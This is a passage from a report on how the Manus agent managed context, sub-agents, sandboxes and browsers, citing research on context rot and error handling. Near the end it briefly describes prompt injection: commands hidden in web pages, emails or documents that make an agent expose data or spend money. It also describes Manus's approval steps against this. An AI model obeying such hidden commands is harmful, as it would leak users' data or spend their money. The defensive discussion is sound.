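Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this effect in a simple experiment. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers a model had in its record, the more often it was wrong at the hundredth turn. This happened even with models that had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but not with versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before they answered.

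Nothing in that record told the models that the earlier answers were wrong, however. Ji was writing about actions that had visibly failed.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied a case closer to Ji's. Their agent used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do chores through text commands in a simulated household called ALFWorld. They paused the agent partway through a task and inserted failed commands, with error messages, into its record without changing the household itself. One failed command lowered the success rate by more than 4 percentage points, and three lowered it by more than 8. Harmless text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failed commands lowered it by 2 to 4 points more. The agent did better when the researchers deleted its own failures from the record.

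This is direct evidence against keeping every error, at least for a small model. But the inserted failures had changed nothing in the simulated house, so the agent lost little by not knowing about them.

In a sandbox, a failed action often still changes something. A program that crashes halfway may leave an incomplete spreadsheet, and deleting the crash from the record does not repair the file. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They stopped agents that had saved a wrong value and let two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue from the same point.

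With the error left in the record, the models got 50% of the next items right. When the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place, the share fell to 44%. When they kept the error and added a note that explained it and gave the right value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful information. Falsifying the record is worse than deleting a failed step, so the experiment supports Ji's reasoning more than the exact rule.

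In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego cite Ji's advice and compare keeping a failed call with removing it. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one version, they removed the failed call and gave the model a short note on what had gone wrong and what to do about it. In another, they kept the call and added the same note in a new message after it.

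Removing the failed call made almost no difference for most of the models. The exceptions were two Llama models, which kept trying after errors they could not fix, such as a refusal of access, when the call was missing. The larger one correctly gave up in 2% of those cases when the researchers had removed the call, and in 100% when they had kept it and added the note.

Adding the note mattered more than whether the failed call was kept or removed. In records from real programming sessions, two models chose the right next action about 34 percentage points more often with the failed call and the note than with the failed call alone. Part of that gain is unsurprising because the note included instructions on what to do. But the result suggests that an error message alone is often not enough, and Ji's post does not mention adding anything to it.

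Manus was probably right to keep errors, because its agent worked on files that a failed step could damage and ran on models much larger than Qwen3-8B. The studies give less support to keeping every failure. An agent that has tried the same broken link five times learns little from the last four attempts, and they may well make its next step worse.

### Varying the format

The tendency to imitate also caused errors in repetitive work. Ji wrote that when Manus went through a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the record was full of them. For example, if the first ten candidates all had their work experience on the first page, the agent might not look at the second page of the eleventh résumé. Ji reported that Manus overgeneralised as a result and sometimes invented information.

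Manus responded by making the record less uniform. It used several templates for writing down actions and results, changed the wording, and slightly varied the order and layout.

This can be reconciled with the rule about consistent formatting. The cache requires only that text stay the same once it is in the record, so the eleventh résumé can look different from the tenth. The scaffolding could choose a template at random when it first added a result and then leave that result alone. Ji did not explain how Manus combined the rules, but any method that changed earlier text would have lost the cache.

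*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) confirms the problem in tests of ten models. An answer already in the conversation drew later answers towards it, even when the user had not asked for anything similar. Wrong answers lowered the models' performance, and five repetitions of a mistake did more harm than one. After seeing one working solution to a programming problem, the models also tended to repeat its approach and explored fewer alternatives.

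As a remedy, they trained models on conversations that contained mistakes, which Manus could not do with models it rented. They did not test varied formatting, which is the least certain of Ji's techniques because a model could copy the sequence of actions just as easily if the scaffolding changed the template for recording them.

By October Manus was also deliberately using the model's tendency to imitate earlier tool calls. When a record became too long, the scaffolding shortened the older calls but kept the most recent ones in full. Ji said that otherwise the model would copy the shortened form and omit the same fields from its own calls.

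## How it handled long tasks and divided work among sub-agents

A single web page or PDF could add thousands of tokens to Manus's record of a task, so most of an agent's record is material it has read. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent. An agent rarely needs all of that text again, but it can't predict which parts it will need.

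### Falling quality in long contexts

By October 2025 some models had context windows of a million tokens, but Ji said in the LangChain talk that most models got worse at around 200,000. They repeated themselves, responded more slowly and did poorer work, a decline engineers call "context rot". Ji advised developers to test for the point where the decline begins, typically between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, and to shorten the record before reaching it. He did not give the exact limit Manus used.

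Outside tests support the general claim. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking a question about it. The models became less reliable as researchers added irrelevant text, even though the question and the sentence stayed the same. The decline was steeper when the question and the sentence had less in common. Chroma sells software for finding relevant text, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem, but it released the code for repeating the tests.

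Finding a sentence is much simpler than running a fifty-step task. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models that searched for answers to difficult questions. As the record grew, the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they marked as uncertain. This happened well before their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full, and sometimes on questions they usually answered correctly. Prompting them to continue hardly helped. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs this way without the extra prompt and 57.8% with it.

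Manus theorized in *Wide Research*, a post from 29 October 2025, that models learn mostly from short chatbot conversations, so they hurry to finish once their output becomes long. That would fit what Xia and colleagues found, but Manus published no experiment to support it.

### Files as memory

Manus used the sandbox's file system as the agent's memory. Files could hold far more than a context window, and the agent could read them back later. Ji said the scaffolding always instructed the model to write down its main findings as it worked, in case older results dropped out of the record sooner than expected. The engineers preferred plain text divided into lines because the model could fetch a few lines without loading the whole file.

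The agent searched its files with ordinary commands that match file names or text patterns. Some products build an index that finds passages by meaning, but each Manus session had a new sandbox, and Ji said there was no time to build an index while the user waited. The drawback of the simpler method is that a search for "admission" would miss a note about ticket prices that didn't use the word.

A separate feature called Knowledge carried a few preferences from one task to the next. An agent reviewed the conversation and suggested what to remember, for example that the user always wanted results in Excel. The user could accept or reject the suggestion.

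### Compaction, then summarization

Manus had a full and a compact form of every tool call and its result. If the agent saved a long report, the full form contained the report's text and file path, while the compact form had only the path. The compact form kept the address for a web page and the query for a search. Ji called this compaction reversible because the agent could open the file or page again.

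That is true of a file if nothing has changed it since. It is less certain for the web, where a page can change or fail to load the second time, and the same search can return different results. The agent's own notes gave some protection against this.

When the record approached the limit, the scaffolding might compact the oldest half of the tool calls and leave the newer ones in full. It then checked how much space this had freed.

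In a hypothetical task where each call and its result add 3,000 tokens, 50 calls fill 150,000 tokens, not counting the opening instructions. Cutting the oldest 25 to 200 tokens each reduces the total to 80,000, leaving room for another 23 calls before it reaches 150,000 again. The table continues this example, assuming the scaffolding always compacts the oldest half of all the calls so far.

| Round of compaction | Calls so far | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens gained |
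|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 150,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Second | 73 | 149,000 | 118,200 | 30,800 |
| Third | 83 | 148,200 | 134,200 | 14,000 |
| Fourth | 88 | 149,200 | 140,800 | 8,400 |

The gains shrink because most of the oldest half is already compact. The fourth round frees only 8,400 tokens, enough for three more calls. It also breaks the KV cache, so the model has to reprocess about 132,600 tokens.

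Once compaction gained this little, Manus turned to summarization, in which a model writes a summary to replace the older part of the record. If the summary in the invented task takes 3,000 tokens and the last five calls stay in full, the record falls to 18,000 tokens. Anything the summary leaves out is lost from the record, so Manus might move important material into files before summarizing. It sometimes also saved the entire record as a log the agent could search later, though the log only helps if the model realises that something is missing.

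The summarizing model worked from the full versions of the calls, not the compact ones. A compact entry for a pool's website contains the address but not the ticket price, so a summary made from it could show that the agent visited the page but not what it found there.

Ji's team had tried many ways of asking for a summary and found that it worked best to have the model fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the user's goal, the files it had changed and the point where it had stopped. Manus kept the last few calls and their results in full after the summary so that the model could continue its work. Without them, Ji said, the model sometimes changed its style and tone.

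Good outside evidence supports trying the simpler method first. Lindenbauer and colleagues gave SWE-agent 500 programming problems and compared three ways of handling its record: leaving it alone, replacing tool results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder, and having a model summarize the older turns. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model they tested, placeholders cut the average cost of a problem from $1.29 to $0.61, and summaries cut it to $0.64. The agent solved 53% to 55% of the problems in all three cases.

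Shortening the record sometimes hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason before answering, solved 40.4% of the problems with the full record, 36.4% with placeholders and 31.4% with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried a hybrid of the two methods, which cost 7% less than placeholders alone. Manus combined them in a broadly similar way, but its agent did much more web research, where a dropped result is harder to recover than a code file.

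### Two ways of using a sub-agent

The main agent can also keep its record short by handing part of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context window. The main agent then receives the result without all the pages the sub-agent read. Ji described two ways of doing this, which differ in how much information the sub-agent starts with.

The main agent can send a sub-agent just an instruction, which takes few tokens. This suits a task that is easy to describe and where the main agent needs only the result, such as finding a particular piece of code in a large program.

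The main agent can also share its whole history with a sub-agent, including every earlier tool call and result. Ji recommended this for work such as a research report that depends on many earlier searches and notes. If those notes were in files instead, a sub-agent that needed all of them would have to read them one by one, which takes time and may use even more tokens. Another example, from the December summary of Ji's talk, is a sub-agent that fixes a program and needs to know which repairs have already failed.

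Sharing the history with a sub-agent is expensive because the sub-agent can't use the main agent's KV cache. It has its own standing instructions and tools, so its input begins differently. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Ji quoted in July, a sub-agent's first reading of a 100,000-token history would cost $0.30, whereas the main agent could reread it from the cache for $0.03. Sending only a 500-token instruction would cost less than 0.2 cents.

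Some developers thought it better not to divide the work at all. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published a warning titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Its example is a pair of sub-agents asked to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the original. The main agent then has to combine these mismatched pieces.

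Giving both sub-agents the full history would prevent some misunderstandings, but they could still choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan argued that every action contains small decisions of this kind and that conflicting ones ruin the result. Cognition advised using a single agent and, for very long tasks, adding a second model to compress the agent's history, much as Manus did with summarization.

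Ji agreed with the warning and called keeping several agents in step "a nightmare". Manus still used a few kinds of sub-agents: a general agent that did most of the work, a planner, an agent that managed Knowledge, and perhaps one for registering data services. Ji saw no reason to copy the way companies divide work among designers, programmers and managers, which he attributed to the limits of what one person can take in. The main agent called most sub-agents, including the planner, as tools. For a complicated search, it called a single function, and a sub-agent ran the queries and returned the findings in a fixed format.

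Cognition later moved closer to this position. In April 2026, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that several agents could work well together if only one of them made changes, and recommended having a manager split the work among other agents and combine their results. Cognition had also found that an agent reviewing code did better without the history of the agent that wrote it, so a short instruction can have advantages besides being cheaper.

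Xia and colleagues compared sub-agents with methods of shortening the record. The table gives two models' average accuracy across three sets of search questions.

| Treatment of the record | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Older tool results dropped | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Older results dropped, then a summary | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
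| Sub-agents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Every method worked better than leaving the record unchanged, but sub-agents worked best for only one of the models. Part of the improvement came from the models working longer. On the hardest set, Qwen3.5 made about 22 tool calls per question with the unchanged record and 57 with sub-agents. Xia and colleagues concluded that the methods help mainly because they keep a model searching when it would otherwise have stopped.

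### Wide Research

Manus launched Wide Research on 31 July 2025 for subscribers to its top plan, and had opened it to all subscribers by the end of October. The launch post, *Introducing Wide Research*, describes a system that processed hundreds of items in parallel. Every sub-agent was a complete, general-purpose copy of Manus with no fixed role. The company's October post and Ji's talk explain how the main agent split a job and combined the results, which the launch post does not cover.

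Suppose the organiser of the swimming club now has a list of 250 pools. The main agent splits her request into 250 tasks, one per pool, and gives each to its own sub-agent. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window, all of Manus's tools and its own internet connection, and has no contact with the other sub-agents. When it finishes, it returns its findings to the main agent, which combines them into a table or report.

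Ji said the company internally called this "agentic map reduce", after MapReduce, a method of splitting a large computation among many computers and combining their answers. Before starting the sub-agents, the main agent had to define the fields of the result, such as the pool's name, adult price and Sunday hours. Each sub-agent submitted its findings through a special tool, and constrained decoding made the findings fit those fields.

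The fixed fields also saved space in the main agent's context. If 250 sub-agents each returned a 1,000-token report, the main agent would have to read 250,000 tokens, more than Ji considered safe. At 60 tokens each, 250 rows would take up only 15,000. But a sub-agent could still return a wrong price in the correct format.

The two accounts differ on where the sub-agents worked. Manus said each had a complete virtual machine. Ji said the main agent and its sub-agents could share a sandbox, so the main agent only had to pass on the path to a file. The sub-agents may have had separate machines with access to common files, but neither account describes this.

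It is also unclear how many sub-agents ran at once. In a launch demonstration that VentureBeat described, Manus compared 100 sneakers using 100 sub-agents at the same time. A Manus marketing page advertises 500 agents for 500 items, while the company's documentation, *What is Wide Research?*, reports tests with up to 250 items. A help-centre article of the same name, which the company updated for version 1.6, puts the number running simultaneously at 20.

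The help article is probably the best guide to December 2025, since it describes a working limit and mentions the version on sale then. A job could still have had hundreds of sub-agents in total, with most of them queued. With 20 running at a time, the 250 pools would need the equivalent of 13 rounds. Fifty items would need three rounds and five would need one, so Manus's claim that both took roughly the same time would be wrong for items of similar difficulty.

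The agent started Wide Research when it judged that a task would divide into parallel parts. Subscribers could not switch it on themselves. Manus advised against using it for fewer than ten items, where a single agent was cheaper, and for work in which each step depended on the one before.

Each subtask could use at most 50 credits, or 25 cents at December's price. The 250 pools could therefore take up to 12,500 credits, more than three months' allowance on the $20 plan. The help article says sub-agents would use fewer credits than a single agent on the same task, but it gives no figures and doesn't explain what happened when a subtask reached the cap. If the sub-agent had to stop there, it could not research a difficult item as thoroughly as a separate Manus task could.

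According to Manus, version 1.6 moved all sub-agents to the architecture of Max. The help article limits this to tasks in which the user had chosen Max, so other subscribers probably got ordinary sub-agents. The company did not describe any change to how the agent split jobs or joined the results.

### Whether it beat a single agent

Manus claimed that a single agent starts inventing information by the eighth or ninth item on a list, while Wide Research processes the last item as thoroughly as the first. Manus published no measurements for either claim. VentureBeat noted at the launch that Manus had offered no evidence that many sub-agents did better than one capable agent. No outside researcher appears to have tested this on Manus since.

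The claim is plausible for a list of similar, independent items. A sub-agent with one résumé to read can't fall into the habits that Ji saw when one agent worked through twenty, and a price invented for one pool won't affect the research on the next. But Yan's objection still applies on a small scale. If the organiser hasn't said which price she wants, one sub-agent may record the weekday price and another the weekend price, and neither will detect the difference.

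Tests of other agents suggest that dividing work among sub-agents gives a modest advantage. *WideSearch* (2025) is a benchmark of 200 tasks that require large tables of facts, such as every concert Taylor Swift gave between 2010 and May 2025. It tested seven model configurations, first as single agents and then with a main agent that divided the work among parallel sub-agents. Scores were based on individual table cells, and wrong or missing entries lowered them. All seven configurations scored 3 to 7 points higher out of 100 when they divided the work.

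Claude Sonnet 4's score, for example, rose from 57.9 to 62.2 with sub-agents. It also made more than three times as many searches and page visits, which may account for some of the gain. Completely correct tables were still rare, at 2.3% for the single agent and 3.6% with sub-agents. People working alone managed 20%, which shows how strict that standard is for tables with hundreds of entries.

*A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system built on the same principle as Wide Research. It reports higher scores on WideSearch than the other agent systems it was compared with, and a running time 45.8% shorter than representative multi-agent systems. The main agent first searches for the items that belong in the table, then divides them up. After joining the results, it checks for gaps and sends agents out again to fill them. Manus has not described an automatic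 check of this kind, although a user could ask it to research particular rows again. The organiser with a finished list of 250 pools would need the initial search less than someone who asked Manus to find every public pool in the country, because a pool missing from the main agent's list would never get a sub-agent.

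## How it operated a computer, a browser and other software

Manus worked on Linux virtual machines in the cloud. Ji said in the October talk that the company felt confident calling Manus a general agent because these machines gave it a command line and a text editor, with which it could in theory do anything a junior intern could do on a computer. In practice, what it could do also depended on which programs were installed, which websites allowed it access and which accounts the user let it use.

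### The virtual computer

The software that created these machines came from E2B, a startup that supplies virtual computers for AI agents. Much of the public detail about the arrangement comes from Tizkova's case study on E2B's website, *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*.

Tizkova worked on E2B's growth, so the case study is also an advertisement. It quotes Manus's co-founder Zhang Tao calling E2B "the best solution" and includes an unexplained estimate that, without E2B, Manus would have needed three to five engineers and months of work. The technical details are easier to believe because they mostly agree with what Manus and Amazon published separately.

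A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, but shares a physical server with many others. E2B used Firecracker, an Amazon design for very small virtual machines that start quickly. Tizkova says they start in about 150 milliseconds, close to Amazon's figure of 125. Manus ran E2B's software on its own machines rather than in E2B's cloud.

Manus had first tried Docker, which packages programs in "containers" that share the core of the server's operating system. The containers took 10 to 20 seconds to start. At the year's average of about 280,000 sandboxes a day, 15-second starts would have added up to nearly 1,200 hours of waiting a day, compared with about 12 hours at 150 milliseconds.

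Another reason Tizkova gives for rejecting Docker is that the agent needed a real operating system to install applications and Python packages. This overstates the difference, since developers routinely install both in containers. In *Building Intelligent Research Agents with Manus*, Manus engineer Leo (2025) told a workshop that the websites Manus built came with a full Docker image on which users could install anything. Isolation is a better argument for virtual machines. Each has its own operating system kernel, so a hostile program has more to break through before it reaches another customer's work.

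Inside the sandbox, the agent could run programs in Python, JavaScript and Bash, the language of the Linux command line. It could also create and delete files and use Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* reports that a tester found Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, and the code editor Visual Studio Code, which users could open to look at the agent's code. Ji described the system as the company's own customised Linux. Both could be right if Manus had started from Ubuntu and added its own programs.

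The agent operated this computer mainly through code. In Latent Space's *Why Every Agent needs Open Source Cloud Sandboxes*, a podcast from spring 2025, E2B's chief executive said that, as far as he knew, Manus used the full computer but did not run a graphical desktop. It could shrink a photograph with a command, for example, but it would not open a photo editor and drag the corner of the picture with a mouse. The browser was the main exception.

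In January 2026, sixteen days after Meta announced the purchase, Manus published a description of its sandbox. The agent and the user both had root access (unrestricted control of the machine) and could even format the disk. Any damage stayed inside the sandbox, and if the machine became unusable, Manus created a new one and continued the task.

In a talk earlier in 2025, summarised in ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context* (2025), Zhang explained the benefit of running Manus in a cloud sandbox. Cursor, an AI code editor, ran on the programmer's own computer and had to ask before each action because a mistake could break something. Manus could install and delete things without asking, and the user could close the laptop and wait for a notification. But the sandbox couldn't prevent harm outside it, such as the agent sending the wrong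 email.

### How long a sandbox lasted

Leo estimated that a typical task took three to five minutes, though E2B's sandboxes could run for hours. They could also pause while the agent waited for a user to answer a question or log in to a website, then resume with the same files and programs. Some requests did not need a sandbox. When a request through Manus's programming interface did not specify a mode, a router sent it to either a simple chat model or the full agent.

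Manus wrote in January that an idle sandbox went to sleep with its files intact and woke up when the user returned. Manus could delete it after 7 days of continuous sleep for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers. Tizkova's case study, which dates from the spring, says paid users could save information in a sandbox for up to 14 days. Manus probably changed the limit in between, so the January figures are the better guide to the product Meta bought.

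When a user reopened a task whose sandbox had been deleted, Manus created a new sandbox and restored the finished files, the user's uploads, and any slides or web projects. It did not restore temporary files or the code the agent had written along the way.

This also limits Ji's claim that compaction was reversible. If Manus treated the agent's working notes as temporary files, an agent resuming an old task could have a compacted record that pointed to notes that no longer existed.

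A new task started with an empty sandbox. The user's saved logins, accepted Knowledge entries and connected accounts carried over, as did a Project's files and instructions, but programs and working files did not. The sandbox went to sleep when idle, which made it unsuitable for programs that had to run all the time, such as a bot that answers messages at night. Manus advised users to publish such programs as web applications. In 2026 the company began selling a permanent machine for this purpose. Manus' *What is the Cloud Computer* contrasts this machine with the "temporary sandbox" that ordinary tasks used.

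### Three layers of action

By October 2025, according to Ji, Manus had arranged the agent's abilities in three layers: function calls, programs installed in the sandbox, and code that used software packages and outside services. Ji said that everything in the talk was already in the product, but also that the company was still experimenting with this arrangement, so some details may have changed by December.

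The model had a small, fixed set of basic function calls for reading and writing files, running commands, searching files and the internet, and operating the browser.

Manus had written its own programs for more specialised work in the sandbox, including file converters and a speech recogniser. The standing instructions gave the programs' folder and listed the most common ones, but did not explain how to use them. The model could run a program with `--help` to print its usage instructions. The company could therefore add an ability by installing a program, without changing the list of functions or losing the KV cache.

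For example, the organiser of the swimming club might upload an hour-long recording of a committee meeting and ask what the members decided about lane fees. The agent could look up how the speech recogniser works and have it write the transcript, perhaps 9,000 words, to a file. It could then search the file for "fee" and read only the lines around each match, whereas a function that returned the whole transcript would add all of it to the record.

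Ji said these programs were less suitable for quick exchanges that the user wanted to watch, because Manus had to show on screen what its agent was doing. This may be why browsing remained a set of functions.

In the third layer, the agent wrote Python scripts that could use a software package, such as a library for 3D design, or request data from an outside service. Manus had bought access to some of these services, and the keys were already in the sandbox. In one of Ji's examples, the agent analyses a year of a company's share prices. The script downloads the prices and does the calculation, and only the result goes into the model's context.

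A script can also combine several actions. To report the weather in a list of cities, an agent may need to get the cities' names, look up each one's identification number and then request each forecast. The model can write this whole sequence once as a script and read the answer, rather than take a separate step for each function call.

Researchers had already proposed CodeAct, an agent that does everything by writing scripts, and Manus tried it. But Ji said that constrained decoding, which kept function calls in the right format, does not work well on scripts. A script can take almost any form, so it can go wrong in more ways. Manus therefore used scripts for calculations and large amounts of data, and function calls or installed programs for the rest.

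The model operated the computer, the browser and other software in the same way, through function calls. To run a script, it called one function to write the file and another to execute it.

### Why MCP went through the command line

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software and data. To support it, a developer writes a small server that offers tools such as "search pages" or "create event". An agent normally loads the definitions of these tools into the model's context, next to its own functions. Ji said the launch of MCP had completely changed the design of Manus, because users could now add any number of actions to what had been a compact, fixed set.

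If the organiser connected five services with 20 tools each, and each tool's definition took 200 tokens, the definitions would add 20,000 tokens to every input. Over the invented 50-step task, at the Claude Sonnet prices Ji quoted in July, they would cost about 35 cents even if the cache worked perfectly. That would raise the task's input cost by 30%, though she might use only two of the tools. A long, changing list would also cause the lost caches and wrong tool choices that Ji had warned about in July.

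Manus's sandbox included a program that called MCP tools from the command line, so the model's list of functions stayed the same no matter how many services a user connected.

The method has drawbacks. The model may need an extra step or two to find out which tools a service has and how to call them. Because the model writes the call as an ordinary command, constrained decoding can check that the model is running a command, but presumably not that the command is correct. Ji gave no figures for how often such calls failed.

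### How many tools it had

Published counts of Manus's tools range from 10 to 29. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reported 29 in March, after a user had extracted files from the sandbox. Zhang gave 27 in the case study, whose video E2B (2025) dates to 29 May. Ji mentioned 10 to 20 functions in October.

The redesign probably explains most of the difference. In the spring Manus gave the model nearly all its tools as functions, and by the autumn it had moved many of them into installed programs. Ji's number leaves out the utilities, the Python packages and every tool that a user connected through MCP, so it doesn't mean that the agent could do less. The best available figure for December is 10 to 20 functions, but it is an offhand estimate from two months earlier.

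### One task in the cloud browser

Suppose the organiser asks Manus to book a lane at one of the pools for Sunday morning. The pool has no MCP server, so Manus has to use the pool's website.

The agent had a real Chromium browser with a window the user could watch. To control it, Manus used part of Browser Use, an open-source project for connecting models to browsers. Ji confirmed this soon after the launch, according to KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone's debating*. Zhang later said, according to ZenML, that Manus had taken only the layer that communicates with the browser, not the project's agent.

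The model starts by calling a browser function with the address of the pool's website. The scaffolding loads the page and sends back the text in the visible part of the page, a screenshot of that part, and a copy of the screenshot with a box around everything the agent can click. The text has the exact opening hours, which a model could misread in a picture. The plain screenshot shows the layout, so the model can tell which price belongs to which session. The boxes show that a picture of a swimmer, for example, is also a link.

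The model has to indicate which item to select. Many browser agents number the boxes, so the model can reply with "14" and the software can work out where on the page to click. In others, the model gives the position directly. ZenML mentions the boxes but doesn't mention numbers.

After the model chooses the "Book a lane" link, the scaffolding clicks it and returns the text and screenshots of the new page. The model fills in the date with another call. It receives only the visible part of the page, so it may have to scroll down to find the Sunday sessions, and each scroll is another step.

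The agent could also combine browsing with code. Leo described asking Manus to collect the details of more than 70 talks from a conference website. It opened the page, read the HTML and ran JavaScript to expand the entries, then wrote a Python script to collect the details and convert the times. In another case, Manus wrote a script that opened six automated browsers and searched a Singapore government website for free pickleball courts. Such scripts are much faster than clicking through the pages, provided the agent has understood how the site works.

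Zhang described the three inputs in mid-2025, and the company could have changed them by December. Its documentation from late November confirms only that the agent visited pages, clicked buttons, filled in forms and extracted data while the user watched.

### Handing control to the user

The pool's website now asks the organiser to log in. According to Manus' *Cloud Browser*, in a step called "Take Over", the user received a notification, took control of the browser, completed the login or verification and handed control back to the agent, which continued from there. The same happened when a site sent a code by text message or displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

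Manus promised not to collect anything the user typed during a takeover. Its launch statement for the feature, *Introducing Cloud Browser*, also required a takeover for payment details, so the organiser would enter her own card number. The agent was supposed to ask for approval before any major action, such as placing an order or sending an email.

Ji confirmed in October that sensitive operations in the browser or the sandbox needed the user's approval, and that users who refused had to finish the step themselves. Ji described this as temporary. A web page can contain hidden instructions for the agent, a trick called prompt injection, and Ji thought an application company could not solve that problem alone. Manus was working with its model suppliers, including Anthropic and Google, and expected to hand over control less often as their protections improved. It also checked the sandbox's outgoing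 traffic for access keys.

Ji's account and the documentation agree on the rule, so it was very probably part of the product. But neither fully lists the actions that counted as sensitive or shows how reliably the agent recognised them. Orders, emails and card payments clearly counted, but accepting a website's terms or cancelling a free booking might not have.

After a login, Manus offered to save it. If the user agreed, Manus encrypted the site's cookies and local storage, the data a website uses to recognise a returning visitor, and uploaded them to its servers. It loaded them into its own browser for the next task, so the organiser could book another lane without logging in again, even from a different device.

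Manus told users, correctly, that it did not store their passwords, but a valid login cookie usually opens an account without the password. Users could view saved logins in the settings, delete them or switch the feature off. Manus wrote that deletion would "immediately remove login data across all devices and sandboxes", but noted that sessions already open might stay logged in. To cut off access immediately, a user would also have had to close those sessions or log out on the website itself.

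The need for a human also weakened the promise that users could assign a task and walk away. If the pool's website required a code while the organiser was swimming, the booking had to wait. The cloud browser probably met such checks more often than her browser at home would have, because it connected from a data centre. Websites can recognise data-centre IP addresses and often treat visitors using them as bots.

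### Browser Operator

When Zhang gave his talk, Manus deliberately kept its agent's browser in the cloud, unconnected to the user's own browser. On 18 November 2025 the company introduced Browser Operator, an extension for Chrome and Edge that let the agent work in the user's browser. Manus made it available to all users four days later, so it was part of the product at the time of the sale, although one documentation page still described it as a beta for paying customers.

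The user installed the extension and switched on a connector called "My Browser". When a task needed the browser, Manus asked for permission, which applied to that task only. It then opened a new tab in a group named after the task. The user could watch, click into the tab to take over, or close it to stop the agent.

| | Cloud browser | Browser Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Where it ran | In the sandbox | On the user's computer |
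| Accounts it could use | Those the user had logged in to through Manus | Those already open in the user's browser |
| Connection the website saw | A data centre | The user's home or office |
| Permission to start | None for public pages | Approval for each task |
| User's computer | Could be off | Had to stay on |

Browser Operator was useful mainly for websites that need a login. Manus's examples were customer databases and paid research services such as Crunchbase and PitchBook. If the organiser is already signed in to the pool's website, the agent can open the booking page without a takeover.

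Manus claimed at the launch that there would be "No CAPTCHA interruptions", but warned in its documentation that websites with aggressive bot protection might still need the user's help. Drag-and-drop actions and multi-step forms did not always work either. The problem with forms matters more than the one with dragging, since bookings and applications often have several steps.

Leo demonstrated the extension at the workshop two days after Manus announced a collaboration with Microsoft, so around 21 November. Leo asked for somewhere near the venue to get coffee, and Manus started work without using the browser on the laptop. Leo then sent a second message, "can you use my browser, please?", and after some waiting a Google Maps tab opened in that browser. Manus claimed in its documentation that the agent automatically used the appropriate browser for each task. A coffee search doesn't need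 a login, so the cloud browser may well have been the appropriate one. But the demonstration shows that users who wanted the agent to use a particular browser had to tell it which one.

The company's advice on sensitive accounts was inconsistent. On its cloud browser page, it recommended Browser Operator for banking, with the example "Log into my bank and download last month's statements", but on its Browser Operator page it advised caution with financial accounts. It recommended Browser Operator for banking because a login from the customer's usual IP address is less likely to look suspicious to the bank, but this did not make the agent less likely to make a mistake.

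Running the agent in the user's own browser was arguably less safe than running it in the cloud. In the cloud, it could use only the accounts that the user had chosen to log in to there, while the user's own browser might already be signed in to email, online shops and other accounts. Manus' *My Browser* warned that attackers could hide commands in emails or documents to make the agent expose data or spend money, and told users to supervise the agent and close sensitive tabs.

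### How ChatGPT agent and Claude used browsers

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, worked much like Manus's cloud browser. It had its own virtual computer with a browser and a command line, and it let the user take over to log in. In October, OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, with an agent that could use the customer's signed-in accounts. Manus had a slight practical advantage here, because its customers could keep using Chrome or Edge.

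Anthropic's Claude could operate a whole computer from screenshots by replying with the position to click. If the position is slightly wrong, the click misses. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, Anthropic's guide to its 2026 models, treats click accuracy as the foundation of the method. Manus's text and boxes gave the model more help than a screenshot alone, but only on web pages.

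In late 2025 Anthropic was also testing an extension for the user's own browser, now called Claude in Chrome. By 2026 it also offered a separate built-in browser, and users of its Cowork agent could choose between the two. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* involved a similar choice, with Chrome for sites that needed a login and a separate browser for public pages. Manus had such an arrangement by the end of 2025, and its larger competitors also adopted one or were already testing it.

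It is harder to compare how reliably the products stopped for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents that includes Manus, found that most developers published little about safety or their evaluations.

### Connectors

For popular services, the agent could use a connector instead of a browser. A connector let it exchange data directly with another company's software, usually through MCP. If the organiser connected Google Calendar, the agent could add the Sunday booking as an event without opening the calendar's website.

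Manus' *MCP Connectors* lists Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. It also lists services for sales, payments and programming, such as HubSpot, Stripe and GitHub. A menu that Leo showed in November included Outlook Mail and Google Drive. Manus did not announce the Google Drive connector until 8 December, so it may have released the connector quietly before then, or the announcement may have been for an improved version.

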